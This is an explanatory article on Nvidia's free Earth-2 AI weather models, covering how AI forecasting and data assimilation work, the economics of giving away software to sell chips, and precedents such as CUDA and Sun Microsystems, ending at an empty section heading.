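# Nvidia's open weather models and the demand for its chips

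## What did Nvidia release, and how does AI forecast the weather?

Earth-2 is a family of artificial intelligence (AI) weather models, with software to run them, that the American chipmaker Nvidia gives away. On 26 January 2026, at the annual meeting of the American Meteorological Society in Houston, the company announced three new models. Earth-2 Medium Range forecasts global weather up to 15 days ahead. Earth-2 Nowcasting forecasts storms over the next six hours. Nvidia trained the published version on satellite observations of the contiguous United States, and expects the method to work for other regions with similar satellite coverage (Nvidia, 2026). Earth-2 Global Data Assimilation turns scattered measurements into an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere, which every forecast needs as its starting point.

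Medium Range and Nowcasting went online the same day on GitHub and Hugging Face, two sites where developers share code and AI models. (Nvidia has since agreed to buy Hugging Face for about $12.9 billion.) Nvidia promised in its announcement to release Global Data Assimilation "later this year", and its download page, *Earth-2 Checkpoints* (2026), gives the release date as 16 March.

Nvidia makes its money from hardware, which raises the question of what it gains from releasing a free weather model. News reports on the day said little about this. In the Reuters article *Nvidia unveils AI models for faster, cheaper weather forecasts*, Stephen Nellis described the models as part of "a broader push by the company to provide open-source software", which is powered by Nvidia's chips and ranges from chatbots to self-driving vehicles. Nellis does not attribute this description to anyone at Nvidia,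 and he does not say that the company gives the software away in order to sell the chips.

Bloomberg's *Nvidia Launches AI Technologies to Aid Weather Forecasting* (2026), which Insurance Journal (2026) carried in full, reports that Nvidia hopes the technology "will remove roadblocks to the adoption of AI in the broader economy", but does not mention a push for open software. It adds that Nvidia's chips are central to the surge in AI spending and that weather has long interested the company "because of the intense computing requirements". A reader could easily infer a commercial motive, since weather forecasting takes a lot of computing and Nvidia sells computing, but Bloomberg does not draw that inference.

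Nvidia's own publications support the part of the Reuters remark that describes weather as one item on a long list. In its announcement, Nvidia likened Earth-2 to its open models for AI agents, robots, cars and medicine. By October 2026, Kari Briski (2026) was also listing open models for business data and quantum computing in *NVIDIA Open Models Advance Europe’s Sovereign Intelligence Across Industries*, a post on the company's blog.

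### How a physics-based forecast works

Weather agencies have traditionally forecast by solving equations that describe how air, heat and moisture move. A computer starts with the current state of the atmosphere, calculates the state a short time later, and repeats the calculation from each result until the forecast extends into next week. According to *FourCastNet* (Pathak, Subramanian and colleagues, 2022), Lewis Fry Richardson tried this by hand in 1922 with a slide rule and a table of logarithms, and took six weeks to produce a six-hour forecast for a single point.

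A weather forecast begins with observations. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an intergovernmental body, runs one of the leading global forecasts. It receives around 800 million observations a day and passes about 60 million on to its forecasting system after quality control, according to *From space to forecast*, by Modigliani, Sandu and colleagues. Most observations come from about 90 satellite instruments, and the rest come from weather stations, balloons, aircraft, ships and buoys. Satellites measure radiation, and software infers air temperature and humidity from the wavelengths that different gases absorb and emit.

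Even this many measurements leave gaps, for instance over the oceans and high in the atmosphere, but the forecast model needs a value for every point on its grid. According to *Using a computer model to make a forecast*, a guide from the Met Office, Britain's weather service, forecasters fill the gaps by combining the observations with a forecast of what conditions in between should be. This is called data assimilation. ECMWF's *Data assimilation* describes it as a loop in which the computer takes its most recent short forecast for the present hour, corrects it using newly arrived observations, and starts the next short forecast from the corrected version. The corrections must also obey the laws of physics, so that the pressure, wind and temperature in the finished estimate are consistent with one another. Forecasters call that estimate the initial conditions.

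Mike Pritchard, who directs climate simulation research at Nvidia, estimated that data assimilation accounts for roughly half of the supercomputing load of traditional forecasting. The Next Platform's *Nvidia Takes The Open Road In AI Weather Forecasting* (2026) reported the figure from a press briefing. Pritchard was presenting a product meant to replace data assimilation, so his figure is best treated as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

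The supercomputer solves the equations forward in time from the initial conditions, but only approximately. Clouds and other small features are too small for the grid, and ECMWF's *Modelling and Prediction* says that the model has to represent many such processes in simplified form. The atmosphere is also chaotic, so the tiny errors that are always present in the initial conditions can produce quite different weather several days later.

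Agencies deal with this by running the same forecast many times. ECMWF runs 51 at once, one from its best estimate of the present and 50 from slightly altered versions of it, with small changes to the model too. The set is called an ensemble, and each forecast in it is a member. If ten of the 51 members show a gale in Hamburg on Thursday, the chance of a gale is about 20%. According to a 2022 ECMWF brochure, the grid spacing is 9 kilometres and the forecasts reach up to 15 days ahead, a span forecasters call the medium range. Each extra member requires another full run of the model, and Pathak and colleagues say this added computation is why conventional ensembles stop at about 50.

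### What the AI model replaces

An AI weather model predicts the next state of the atmosphere from patterns in past weather, without solving the equations, so it needs a long and complete record. Nearly everyone uses ERA5, a reconstruction of the world's weather since the mid-20th century. ECMWF made it by running data assimilation over old observations. ERA5 gives hourly values on a grid of about 30 kilometres, at 137 levels of the atmosphere.

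FourCastNet, which Nvidia staff built with researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and several universities, is a fairly simple example. It divides the globe into a grid of 720 by 1,440 points and tracks 20 variables at each, including wind, temperature, pressure and humidity, so one moment of the world's weather is a block of about 21 million numbers. During training, the model takes one block from ERA5 and predicts the block for six hours later. The training program compares the prediction with the ERA5 data for that hour and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to reduce the error. It repeats this over decades of weather, so the model learns to forecast without anyone programming in the laws of motion.

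To make a forecast, the user gives the trained model today's initial conditions, and the model predicts the weather six hours ahead. The user then feeds that prediction back in to get the weather at twelve hours, and so on. In one test, Pathak and colleagues started FourCastNet from 8 September 2018 and ran it for 16 steps, or four days. The forecast captured the formation and track of Super Typhoon Mangkhut, as well as three named storms in the Atlantic. A week-long forecast takes 28 steps, which the model finished in under two seconds, fast enough to make ensembles with a thousand members possible.

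Nvidia also trained Medium Range on ERA5, using data from 1980 to 2019, and tested it on data from 2020, according to *Earth-2 Checkpoints*, AlphaNeural's copy of the model's documentation. Nowcasting uses satellite and radar images instead, because ERA5's 30-kilometre global grid is too coarse to capture a single thunderstorm.

The AI replaces the equation solver, but much of the older system remains. A physics-based model helped produce ERA5, so it influences every AI model trained on that dataset. Gupta, Brenowitz and colleagues (2026) write in *HealDA*, the paper behind Global Data Assimilation, that almost all AI weather models still take their initial conditions, the starting point for each forecast, from conventional data assimilation, which makes them depend on expensive infrastructure. Their model is meant to remove that dependence. It estimates the state of the atmosphere in one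 step from about ten million measurements taken over a 24-hour window, but its training target was also ERA5. ECMWF runs both kinds of forecast. It put an AI model into daily service in February 2025 and an ensemble version in July 2025, and kept its physics-based system.

### Chips, training and open models

All these models use neural networks, programs that mostly multiply and add large arrays of numbers. An ordinary processor (CPU) does a few of these operations at a time, while a graphics processing unit (GPU), Nvidia's main product, does thousands at once. Engineers originally designed GPUs to draw images for video games, but most AI now runs on them because they can do so many calculations in parallel.

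Programmers usually control Nvidia's GPUs through CUDA, Nvidia's own software layer. CUDA does not run natively on other makers' chips, so programs that rely on it need extra work to run elsewhere. But good AI forecasts do not require Nvidia's chips or software. Google DeepMind's weather model GenCast makes a 15-day ensemble forecast in eight minutes on a single tensor processing unit (TPU), an AI chip designed by Google, according to heise online's *Nvidia releases three open-source AI models for weather forecasting*.

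An AI model needs chips for training, which produces its weights, and for inference, which means running the finished model to get a result, here a forecast. Training takes far more computing. Kurth, Subramanian and colleagues (2022) report in *FourCastNet*, a companion paper on the model's computing performance, that they trained the model in 67 minutes on 3,072 GPUs of the JUWELS Booster supercomputer in Germany, or about 3,450 hours of work for one GPU. Inference takes seconds or minutes. Pathak and colleagues expected to train FourCastNet only once, and a weather agency that downloads a finished model can skip training altogether. The agency still needs chips for inference, but one forecast uses very little computing. Any large demand for chips would therefore have to come from users who run a great many forecasts or retrain the model on their own data.

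An open model is one whose trained weights anyone can download and run. Users need a suitable computer, but they don't need permission for each forecast and can keep their data on site. The alternative is a service, where the developer keeps the model and sells its output. Reuters and Bloomberg called the Earth-2 models "open-source", which Bloomberg explained as free to copy or adapt. But licences differ in what they allow. Earth2Studio, Nvidia's toolkit for running weather models, uses Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence, while Global Data Assimilation uses a licence that Nvidia wrote.

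### From a supercomputer to a download

Earth-2 was originally the name of a planned supercomputer. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's founder and its chief executive at the time, announced in November 2021 that it would simulate the earth's climate decades ahead, region by region, as a "digital twin" of the planet. Climate simulations then had grids of 10 to 100 kilometres. Nvidia argued in a post on the plan that simulating clouds requires detail down to metres, which by scientists' estimates would take "millions to billions of times more computing power" than was available. Nvidia planned to close the gap by combining faster chips, AI and large supercomputers. HPCwire (2021) reported that Huang told journalists Nvidia would pay for the whole project. Data Center Dynamics noted that the company gave no architecture, scale, location or date for the machine.

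FourCastNet followed three months later, and Nvidia presented it as "a step toward Earth-2" in a text that the engineering association NAFEMS published. The step was modest in that FourCastNet forecast days of weather rather than decades of climate. Pathak and colleagues found its accuracy comparable to that of the established method, ECMWF's physics-based forecast, for up to three days and somewhat lower after that. It also tracked only 20 variables, while ECMWF's system had more than 150. But it needed only about 10 gigabytes of memory, so a single GPU could forecast global weather without a supercomputer, provided that somebody else supplied the initial conditions.

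By March 2024 Earth-2 had become a cloud platform. According to Mission Critical, customers could send requests to AI models on DGX Cloud, Nvidia's computing service, and get high-resolution simulations back. The free toolkit, Earth2Studio, was first released on 2 May 2024, according to Ecosyste.ms, a registry of open-source software. It runs on the user's own hardware and offers models from ECMWF, Microsoft, Google and others alongside Nvidia's. Nvidia kept adding its own models, such as CorrDiff, which sharpens a coarse forecast into a local one, and a third generation of FourCastNet. The Houston release added most of the missing pieces, and a user can now get from raw observations to a two-week forecast with Nvidia's free software alone. At the briefing Pritchard said that subscribing to a central forecasting service makes sense for some users, but that "sovereignty matters" for countries.

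### What Nvidia sells

Nvidia's revenue in the three months to 25 October 2026 was $115.8 billion, of which $107.6 billion, or 93%, came from data centres, the large computer halls in which most AI runs. These latest results are the first since Huang stepped down as chief executive, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). The data-centre category includes networking equipment, other processors and complete racks of machines as well as GPUs.

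Nvidia sells mostly to very large companies. secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of the company's filing, puts $60.1 billion of the data-centre revenue under "hyperscale", meaning the few companies that run the biggest clouds. Another $47.5 billion came from specialised AI clouds, industry and other enterprises, and $8.2 billion came from everything outside the data centre.

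Data centres made up nearly as large a share of Nvidia's revenue when the Earth-2 models came out. In the financial year that ended on 25 January 2026, the day before the Houston announcement, they brought in $193.7 billion of the company's $215.9 billion revenue, or 90%, according to its annual results (Nvidia, 2026). Gaming brought in $16.0 billion, professional graphics $3.2 billion, and cars and robots $2.3 billion.

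None of these accounts lists weather separately. A forecasting agency that rents GPUs from a big cloud company would account for, at most, a small part of that company's purchases, and one that buys its own servers would be grouped with other enterprise customers. Nvidia's annual results mention Earth-2 once, in the list of data-centre highlights, without a sales figure.

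## Why can giving software away raise a chipmaker's profit?

Nvidia gets no money when someone downloads one of its weather models. But running a model takes a computer, and Nvidia sells chips for those computers. Economists call products that people use together complements. When the price of one falls, people buy more of the other, so a company can sometimes raise its profit by giving one of them away.

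The best-known account of this strategy in the software business is *Strategy Letter V* (2002), an essay by the programmer Joel Spolsky on his site Joel on Software. Spolsky illustrates the strategy with travel. If flights to Miami get cheaper, more people go there and need hotel rooms. *Laws of Tech*, a survey of the strategy, suggests that Spolsky probably drew on *Information Rules*, a 1999 book by the economists Carl Shapiro and Hal Varian.

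### How a cheaper complement sells more chips

Suppose three weather agencies would pay at most $120,000, $70,000 and $50,000 for a forecasting system. The chips cost $60,000 and the software licence costs $40,000, so the system costs $100,000 and only the first agency buys it. If the software becomes free, the system costs $60,000 and the second agency buys it too. The chipmaker has doubled its chip sales without cutting its chip price, and could raise that price to $70,000 and keep both customers.

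Free software still costs something to use. Spolsky notes that economists count the total price, including the time spent setting up a product and retraining people. If installing the free model took $20,000 of staff time, the second agency's total price would be $80,000 and it would not buy. This would be a good reason to give away a toolkit such as Earth2Studio along with the models.

Spolsky advised companies to "commoditize" their complements. This means getting many sellers to offer much the same thing, so that competition pushes the price as low as it can go. Microsoft did this to the personal computer. It licensed its operating system to IBM but kept the right to license it to others, and then sold it to the many firms that had copied IBM's machine. Computers got cheaper, more people bought them, and demand for Microsoft's operating system rose.

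Nvidia is in the opposite position, since it sells the hardware and benefits when software is cheap. Spolsky thought software was much harder to commoditise than hardware, because anyone can swap one hard drive for another, but people notice small differences between programs and dislike switching. Nvidia made video chips in 2002, and Spolsky asked why companies in that business did not try to commoditise games. The answer Spolsky gave was that someone who wants to play Halo will not accept a different game.

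Weather models look easier to replace than games, because two models that forecast tomorrow's temperature in Hamburg predict the same quantity, and an agency can check which came closer. But an agency that has built its daily routine around one model would need time and staff to switch.

### When a free model pays

In *Some Simple Economics of Open Source*, the economists Lerner and Tirole (2002) argued that a company should release software it could have kept to itself if it expects the release to raise its profit on a complementary product by more than it could have earned from the software. They compared this to giving away razors to sell blades. For a similar reason, they argued, Intel's profits would rise if Linux, which is free, replaced Windows on personal computers.

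For a chipmaker the conditions come down to a short calculation. Let D be the extra money that all customers together spend on chips because the free model exists. The chipmaker receives a share s of that spending, and after paying to make the chips it keeps a fraction m of what it receives. Its gain is therefore s × m × D. If the model cost C to develop, giving it away pays when

s × m × D > C

Giving a model away also costs the company any profit it could have made by selling it. Lerner and Tirole thought the temptation to release software was strongest for companies too small or too far behind to earn much from it, because they give up little. Casadesus-Masanell and Llanes modelled how firms choose between open and closed software, and likewise found that firms with weaker products are generally more likely to open some of their technology. Nvidia earns its money from chips rather than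 forecasts, so it may have little to lose by giving its weather models away.

Suppose a model costs $50 million to develop. That figure is invented, but the values used here for m and s are close to Nvidia's own. Nvidia reported a gross margin of 74.8% for the quarter to October 2026, so m is about 0.75. The Daily Upside's *Nvidia Underscores Support for Open-Source AI, a Boon for Hardware Spending* gives estimates of Nvidia's market share of 90% in AI training and 74% in inference, so we set s at 0.8, between the two. Each dollar of extra chip spending then earns Nvidia 0.8 × 0.75, or 60 cents, so D must exceed about $83 million for Nvidia to recover the $50 million.

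A rival with the same margin but only a fifth of the market would earn 15 cents on each dollar of new chip sales, so it would need D to exceed about $333 million. Both companies break even once they sell an extra $67 million of their own chips, but by then the smaller one has also created $267 million of sales for its competitors, compared with $17 million for the larger one.

When a company funds open-source software, its competitors can benefit without paying, which economists call the free-rider problem. Lerner and Tirole expected this problem to keep company spending on open-source projects low unless the beneficiaries formed a consortium to share the cost. A supplier with 80% of the market has less need for a consortium because it gets most of the benefit itself.

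A large company can also afford more failures. The $50 million in the example is about half of one percent of the $9.2 billion in operating expenses that Nvidia reported for its latest quarter. According to *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026), the company has released more than 500 models on that site. If ten models cost $50 million each and only one led to any sales, that one would have to bring in about $833 million of chip spending to pay for all ten. Nvidia could wait for that success much more easily than a small rival could.

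These thresholds are rough. Nvidia expects its gross margin to fall to 71% or 72% next quarter, according to secwatch.observer, which would raise its threshold from $83 million to about $87 million. The calculation also uses Nvidia's overall market share for s, which should be its share of the extra chips that weather forecasters buy. Nvidia's data-centre business took in $107.6 billion last quarter, and $83 million is less than 0.1% of that, so the company's accounts would not show whether a weather model had paid for itself.

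### Where the argument can fail

The calculation assumes that free software doesn't change Nvidia's market share. If a model runs equally well on any chip, customers can take it to a competitor. Li (2026) noted in *Nvidia reportedly acquires Hugging Face for US$12.9 billion* that some of Nvidia's biggest customers are developing their own processors. Huang also promised that Hugging Face would keep supporting other companies' chips under Nvidia's ownership.

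The formula already allows for some new demand going to rivals, since a company with 80% of the market can lose a fifth of that demand and still profit. That holds for a single model, but if portable software makes it easier for customers to leave Nvidia altogether, the company would lose existing sales as well. Losing just 0.1% of last quarter's data-centre revenue would cost it about $81 million in gross profit, more than the cost of the model in the example. The risk therefore depends heavily on how easily the Earth-2 models run on other chips.

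The calculation also includes only spending that would not have happened otherwise. If an agency already owns enough GPUs, or has ordered them for other work, Nvidia gains nothing when the agency downloads a model. D could even be negative, since a single GPU that makes a forecast in seconds can take over work from a much larger machine. But people tend to use more of something when it gets much cheaper, so they might run bigger ensembles, forecast more often, or start forecasting in places that never had a supercomputer.

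Another explanation, which Bill Wong of Info-Tech Research Group gave The Daily Upside, is that customers who save on software "have more money for hardware". Wong was talking about business customers in general, though, and a weather agency that has never paid for an AI model has no such savings.

Many agencies are probably in that position, because other developers' free models already existed, some of them in Nvidia's own toolkit. Another free model can't lower the price further, so it can raise D only if it is better, easier to run, or suited to a job the others don't do. Nvidia might have done just as well by letting others pay for the development.

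Spolsky considered the same puzzle with web browsers. Microsoft was already giving away Internet Explorer when Netscape made its own browser open source. He argued that Netscape needed to stop Microsoft from controlling the only browser, because Microsoft could then have charged for web access indirectly, for example by raising the price of Windows. He admits that this probably credits Netscape's managers with too much foresight. Nvidia could similarly worry that every forecaster will come to depend on a model that runs best on Google's TPUs. If so, releasing free models would be worthwhile to protect s, even if it did little for D.

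Free models can also hurt companies that buy Nvidia's chips. A business that sells forecasts made on GPUs will lose clients if those clients can make the same forecasts themselves, and it may then buy fewer GPUs. Microsoft similarly hurt the computer makers that were its customers. Competition left them with very thin margins, but they sold so many more machines that Microsoft still gained. A forecasting company can also use the free model itself and save the cost of developing its own.

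For AI in general, The Daily Upside suggests that Nvidia may even benefit if open models take money from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which could otherwise spend it on designing their own chips. This strategy would be delicate because the big cloud companies are Nvidia's main customers, and Google Cloud is among the first to receive its newest machines.

### CUDA, a gift that took years to pay

Nvidia made a similar bet with CUDA, its free software for programming GPUs. It put CUDA on every GeForce card, though most of the gamers who bought the cards had no use for it. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Jensen Huang*, Huang explained that developers write programs for platforms that many people own, so Nvidia first had to get CUDA onto millions of computers. Meanwhile, the company wrote books, taught classes and promoted CUDA at universities.

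Huang said that CUDA raised the cost of the cards by 50% when the company's gross margin was 35%, and that gamers would not pay more. On those figures, the cost of making a card that sold for $100 rose from $65 to $97.50, leaving a gross profit of $2.50. Huang recalled that Nvidia's market value fell from between $6 billion and $8 billion to about $1.5 billion, and said that the decision took a decade to pay off.

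Company records from the time are less dramatic than Huang's account. Nvidia (2010) reported a gross margin of 29.4% for the quarter ending in January 2009 and 44.7% a year later, so costs cannot have risen by half on everything it sold. Nvidia's *Fiscal Year 2010 Form 10-K* valued the shares held by outside investors in July 2009 at about $6.7 billion, close to the level Huang remembered from before the fall.

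CUDA was only one of the things hurting Nvidia's profits. According to TweakTown's *NVIDIA reports Q4 fiscal'09 financial results*, annual profit before one-off charges fell from $919 million to $303 million in the year to January 2009, during the financial crisis. A warranty problem and a royalty dispute also added costs.

CUDA attracted users before it increased Nvidia's sales. In its 2010 annual review, Nvidia counted 60,000 active CUDA developers and more than 300 universities in 39 countries that taught it, but still reported sales of Tesla, its line of chips for scientific computing, as part of its professional graphics business. By February 2011, Huang said that investment in mobile and parallel computing was "now driving our growth" (Nvidia, 2011). Gross margin reached a record 48.1% that quarter, according to Nvidia's *2011 Annual Review* (2011). A year later, Nvidia counted its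 GPUs in 35 of the world's 500 most powerful supercomputers, three times as many as the year before.

The big payoff came with deep learning, the method behind most modern AI, which researchers could run on GPUs they already knew how to program. It is hard to say how much of today's revenue Nvidia owes to CUDA rather than to the chips themselves, but a rival now has to match both the software and the hardware.

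Such a long wait makes it harder to break even. If all the extra sales in the earlier example arrived after ten years, and Nvidia could have earned 10% a year by investing the money elsewhere, D would have to be about $216 million instead of $83 million.

In Stratechery's *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Accelerated Computing* (2026), the interviewer described CUDA and the software libraries built on it as one strategy that Nvidia repeats for each industry. Earth-2 fits that description, but it lacks an important advantage that CUDA had. CUDA is tied to Nvidia's chips, so s, the share of the resulting demand that goes to Nvidia, is close to 1. Someone who downloads an open weather model may be able to run it on another company's chips.

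CUDA is also a favourable example because it succeeded. Fortune (2024) described Nvidia's history as one of spending years on technology that had no market until the technology created one. Other companies have made similar investments without finding a market.

### Sun Microsystems, where free software did not save the hardware

Sun Microsystems sold expensive servers and workstations and gave away a lot of software. It released the office suite StarOffice, supported Linux, and developed Java, a system that lets the same program run on many makes of computer. Joel on Software gives a reason for a hardware company to want free office software, but none for it to want Java. If programs run anywhere, customers can buy the cheapest machine. In the formula, Sun was helping to raise D while lowering its own s.

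Sun nevertheless went further. Webster (2006), in *BusinessWeek*, described a company "built on high margins from hardware sales" that was staking its future on open-source software under a new chief executive, Jonathan Schwartz. Schwartz expected more users to bring more service contracts and more sales of systems, according to eWeek's *Sun Sees Shining Future in Open Source*. The analyst Stacey Quandt objected that Sun was already making money from some of the software it planned to give away. This objection concerns Lerner and Tirole's second condition, because Sun was giving up actual income. Schwartz also said in eWeek's *Sun’s ‘Open’-Door Policy* that Sun had put 11,000 engineers to work supporting the communities around its open software.

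The extra hardware sales did not save Sun. By November 2008, it was hoping that a new storage machine that combined off-the-shelf parts with open-source software would turn the company around (Fortune, *Sun gambles big as outlook darkens*, 2008). Oracle bought Sun in 2010.

Free software was only one reason for Sun's decline. Sun had grown quickly during the dot-com boom, which the analyst Jonathan Eunice called "an unnatural period" in an interview with TahawulTech, and its customers' spending fell when the boom ended. The eWeek article *Jonathan Schwartz* also points to problems with marketing, sales and timing. Sun might have declined just as fast if it had charged for everything. But it had no equivalent of CUDA tying users of its free software to its machines, so even if Java had been a great success, Sun's competitors could have benefited more than Sun.

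## What does Nvidia say it gains, and what does it spend?

Nvidia's executives say they expect free AI models to sell Nvidia's chips, much as Sun's managers expected free software to sell Sun's machines. They also say that building models helps Nvidia design better chips, a benefit that doesn't depend on customers.

### The executives' reasons

Bryan Catanzaro, Nvidia's vice president of applied deep learning research, gives the fullest account in ByteByteGo's *How NVIDIA Builds Open Models for the Age of AI*. He said that to design future chips, Nvidia has to know where AI is going, and that the best way to find out is to build models and give them to real users. Researchers can easily fool themselves about a model that nobody outside the company has tried.

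Most teams train a language model with fairly precise numbers and shrink them afterwards, which makes the model somewhat less accurate. Nvidia trained its larger language models with four-bit numbers from the start, which take up less memory and make the arithmetic faster. It tried this because Blackwell, its next generation of GPUs, was going to have fast four-bit circuits. The planned chip influenced the models, so this example shows Nvidia testing a chip feature rather than changing a chip because of something it learned from a model.

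Catanzaro's other reason is commercial. Nvidia grows whenever AI grows, and every team that adopts open models and builds its own AI may buy computing. He said the programme was neither a science project nor charity, and compared it to CUDA, which took more than a decade to gain acceptance.

Kari Briski, Nvidia's vice president responsible for generative AI software for businesses, has mostly said that building models teaches the company about its hardware. In Kantrowitz's *Why Nvidia Is Building Its Own LLMs* (2025), Briski explains that training and running language models at scale teaches Nvidia about storage and networking as well as GPUs. In March 2026 Briski told Wired that Nvidia builds the models "to stretch our systems", according to The Decoder's *Nvidia steps into the open-source AI gap*. Kantrowitz himself makes the link to sales, adding that a company that gets an open model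 working may run bigger jobs on Amazon's or Oracle's cloud, which raises demand for Nvidia's technology.

Both executives say that Nvidia isn't trying to compete with the companies that build the leading models. They have good reason to say so, because OpenAI and Anthropic are customers. Nvidia's quarterly report for the three months to 26 October 2025 also disclosed an agreement to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, which publishes no open models. But *How Nvidia is leveraging DeepSeek R1 surge to cement hardware–model domination*, by the analyst Amanda Liang, describes Nvidia as becoming a competitor to the leading AI labs, although it avoids confronting them directly.

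Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, made the commercial argument most bluntly in July 2026. The Chinese company Moonshot AI had just released Kimi K3, a cheap model that came close to the best American ones and whose weights developers would soon be able to download. Investors sold shares in Nvidia and other chipmakers because they feared that cheaper and more efficient models would need fewer data centres. Huang disagreed. "Free AI should be great for chips," he said in Axios' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang defends Chinese AI amid Kimi panic*, because cheaper models would bring AI to more people and businesses, who would need more computing.

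Huang's remark is a prediction, and he made it while defending a falling share price. It also doesn't explain why Nvidia should pay for its own models when companies such as Moonshot already release theirs.

Catanzaro's hardware argument is one possible answer, since Nvidia learns little about training from models that other companies train. Another is that Nvidia can make sure its models run well on its own chips. In its annual report, Nvidia (2026) warned investors that open-source AI could reduce demand for its products if developers deploy it on competitors' platforms. Huang did not mention that risk to Axios.

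### What they say about weather

Almost all of these statements are about AI in general, usually with language models as the example. Briski was talking about language models and, in one passage, self-driving cars, while Huang was talking about a Chinese language model. ByteByteGo mentions Earth-2 in one sentence, describing it as making professional-grade weather and climate AI available to anyone.

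Huang came closest to explaining why Nvidia makes weather models in his May 2026 letter to shareholders, which opens the annual report. He listed Earth-2 alongside five other families of open models and wrote that they enable "domain-specific intelligence on a common NVIDIA platform". In other words, weather is one more field whose users could work on Nvidia's machines. He made a similar point in March at GTC, Nvidia's developer conference. According to The Next Platform's *The Open Agentic AI World According To Nvidia* (2026), he named Earth-2 as the company's model for "AI physics" and said that Nvidia had invested in AI models "to activate every single industry in the world".

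At the January briefing, Mike Pritchard talked about sovereignty and the computing that data assimilation uses. Those are reasons for a weather service to download the models, but they don't explain what Nvidia gets in return.

The general arguments, such as Briski's point about stretching Nvidia's systems, may not apply to weather. The Decoder reports that Nvidia has trained a language model with 550 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. At four bits each, they would fill about 275 gigabytes. FourCastNet needed only about 10 gigabytes. Newer weather models may be larger, but a model that fits on one GPU is a poor test of the storage and networking in a large data centre. Nvidia could still learn from weather models how its chips handle scientific data.

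The argument that open models increase demand for chips is also stronger for language models than for weather models. In its annual report, Nvidia links open models to chip sales through tokens, the small pieces of text that a language model produces. As developers build more with the models, they generate more tokens and need more computing. A company can have thousands of AI agents doing useful office work all day. A weather service could run a larger ensemble for each forecast, but it needs a new forecast only when it has new observations, so it has no comparable work to run around the clock.

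Earth-2 goes back to 2021, while the statements from Catanzaro, Briski and Huang date from 2025 and 2026. Those statements may explain why Nvidia continues to release weather models, but they are weaker evidence of why it started releasing them.

### Earth-2 among Nvidia's other models

ByteByteGo, Briski in her October 2026 post, and Nvidia in an announcement on 1 December describe seven families that cover very different fields:

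- Nemotron is a family of language models for coding and office work. Nvidia plans to release the first model of the fourth generation in early 2027.
- Cosmos simulates physical scenes and predicts what will happen next in them, so that developers can create training data for robots and cars.
- GR00T turns camera images and instructions into movements for humanoid robots. The version announced in December learns from human demonstrations.
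- Alpamayo helps self-driving vehicles understand a road scene and plan what to do. Its latest version also covers machines for farming, construction and mining.
- BioNeMo covers biology and drug discovery, and includes a protein-design model that Nvidia built with the University of Washington.
- Ising helps the builders of quantum computers calibrate their machines and correct errors.
- Earth-2 forecasts the weather.

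Nvidia has also added Kumo, which makes predictions from business records, for example to detect fraud.

GR00T and Alpamayo both use Cosmos for reasoning, so money spent on Cosmos also supports those two products. ByteByteGo doesn't describe a similar link for Earth-2.

Weather has not been prominent in Nvidia's recent announcements. Huang listed Earth-2 among the six families in his May letter, but the business highlights in the same annual report mention only Nemotron, Cosmos and Alpamayo. Briski's October overview of the portfolio ranged from language models to quantum computing but did not include Earth-2. None of the seven summary points at the top of the December announcement is about weather.

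Both announcements were mainly about new products, so Nvidia may have had no new weather model to present. But they also show where it has found large customers. In October, Briski named SAP, Siemens, Porsche, Revolut and Snowflake among the companies working with the other families. Nvidia reports $6 billion in sales from "physical AI", its term for robots, vehicles and similar machines, for the financial year to January 2026, but gives no sales figure for weather.

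Nvidia has continued the programme since Huang's departure. Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, is now also interim chief executive, according to Xinhua, and the December announcement came after the change of leadership.

### What the $26 billion is for

In March 2026 Wired reported that Nvidia would spend $26 billion on open models over five years. According to The Decoder, Wired found the figure in a filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, and Nvidia executives confirmed the plans in interviews. Other outlets reported the investment differently. Liang wrote that Nvidia had "announced" it on 11 March and that the money was for large language models. The Next Platform also wrote that Nvidia had confirmed the figure, but printed it as $26 million.

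The Decoder does not say which filing Wired used, but a matching amount appears in Nvidia's quarterly report for the period to 26 October 2025. In a note on its commitments, Nvidia stated that it had signed $26 billion of multi-year cloud service agreements, which are contracts to rent computing from cloud companies. The annual report, filed in February 2026, gives an updated total of $27 billion. The two filings give the following payment schedules.

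| Financial year | Commitments in October 2025 | Commitments in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 (last quarter) | $1 billion | |
| 2027 | $6 billion | $7 billion |
| 2028 | $6 billion | $6 billion |
| 2029 | $5 billion | $5 billion |
| 2030 | $4 billion | $5 billion |
| 2031 | $4 billion (including later years) | $2 billion |
| 2032 and later | | $2 billion |
| Total | $26 billion | $27 billion |

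In the October filing, Nvidia said it expected to use the agreements for research and development and for DGX Cloud, the computing service it offers customers. In the January version, it mentioned only research and development. It did not mention open models in either note. Nvidia's research and development includes designing new chips and the software that runs on them, so training open models is only one possible use of the rented computers.

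In a commentary on the October results, Nvidia reported that the commitments had more than doubled in a single quarter, from $12.6 billion to $26.0 billion. They could shrink, because the cloud companies may cut, cancel or resell some of the capacity.

So the filing supports a narrower claim than the headlines make. Nvidia has promised to rent about $26 billion of computing over a little more than five years, and some of that will probably go towards open models. The executives' confirmation deserves some weight, since they know what the company plans to do with the computers. But The Decoder and The Next Platform report it without quoting it, so it isn't clear whether the executives confirmed that Nvidia would spend the whole amount on open models or only that it would invest heavily in them. Wired's figure may also come from a separate plan of the same size, though such a coincidence seems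 unlikely.

If the figure comes from the cloud agreements, Nvidia's spending on open models could be well below $26 billion. It could also be higher, because the agreements don't cover salaries or computers Nvidia owns.

Nvidia could afford even the full amount. Spread evenly over five years, it comes to $5.2 billion a year, or 28% of the $18.5 billion that Nvidia spent on research and development in the last financial year. In the three months to 26 April 2026, that spending rose to $6.3 billion, from $4.0 billion a year earlier.

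At a gross margin of about 75%, Nvidia would need roughly $35 billion in extra sales to earn back $26 billion. At the latest quarter's pace, its data-centre business would take in about $2.15 trillion over five years, so a 1.6% increase in those sales would be enough and would be too small to stand out in the accounts.

The Next Platform argues that Nvidia is perhaps the only company that can afford to give its models away, because it recovers the money through hardware sales. Meta has also released open models, but it sells no AI chips and may eventually find the releases too expensive. Other profitable chipmakers still have to decide whether giving models away is worthwhile.

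### What Earth-2 might cost

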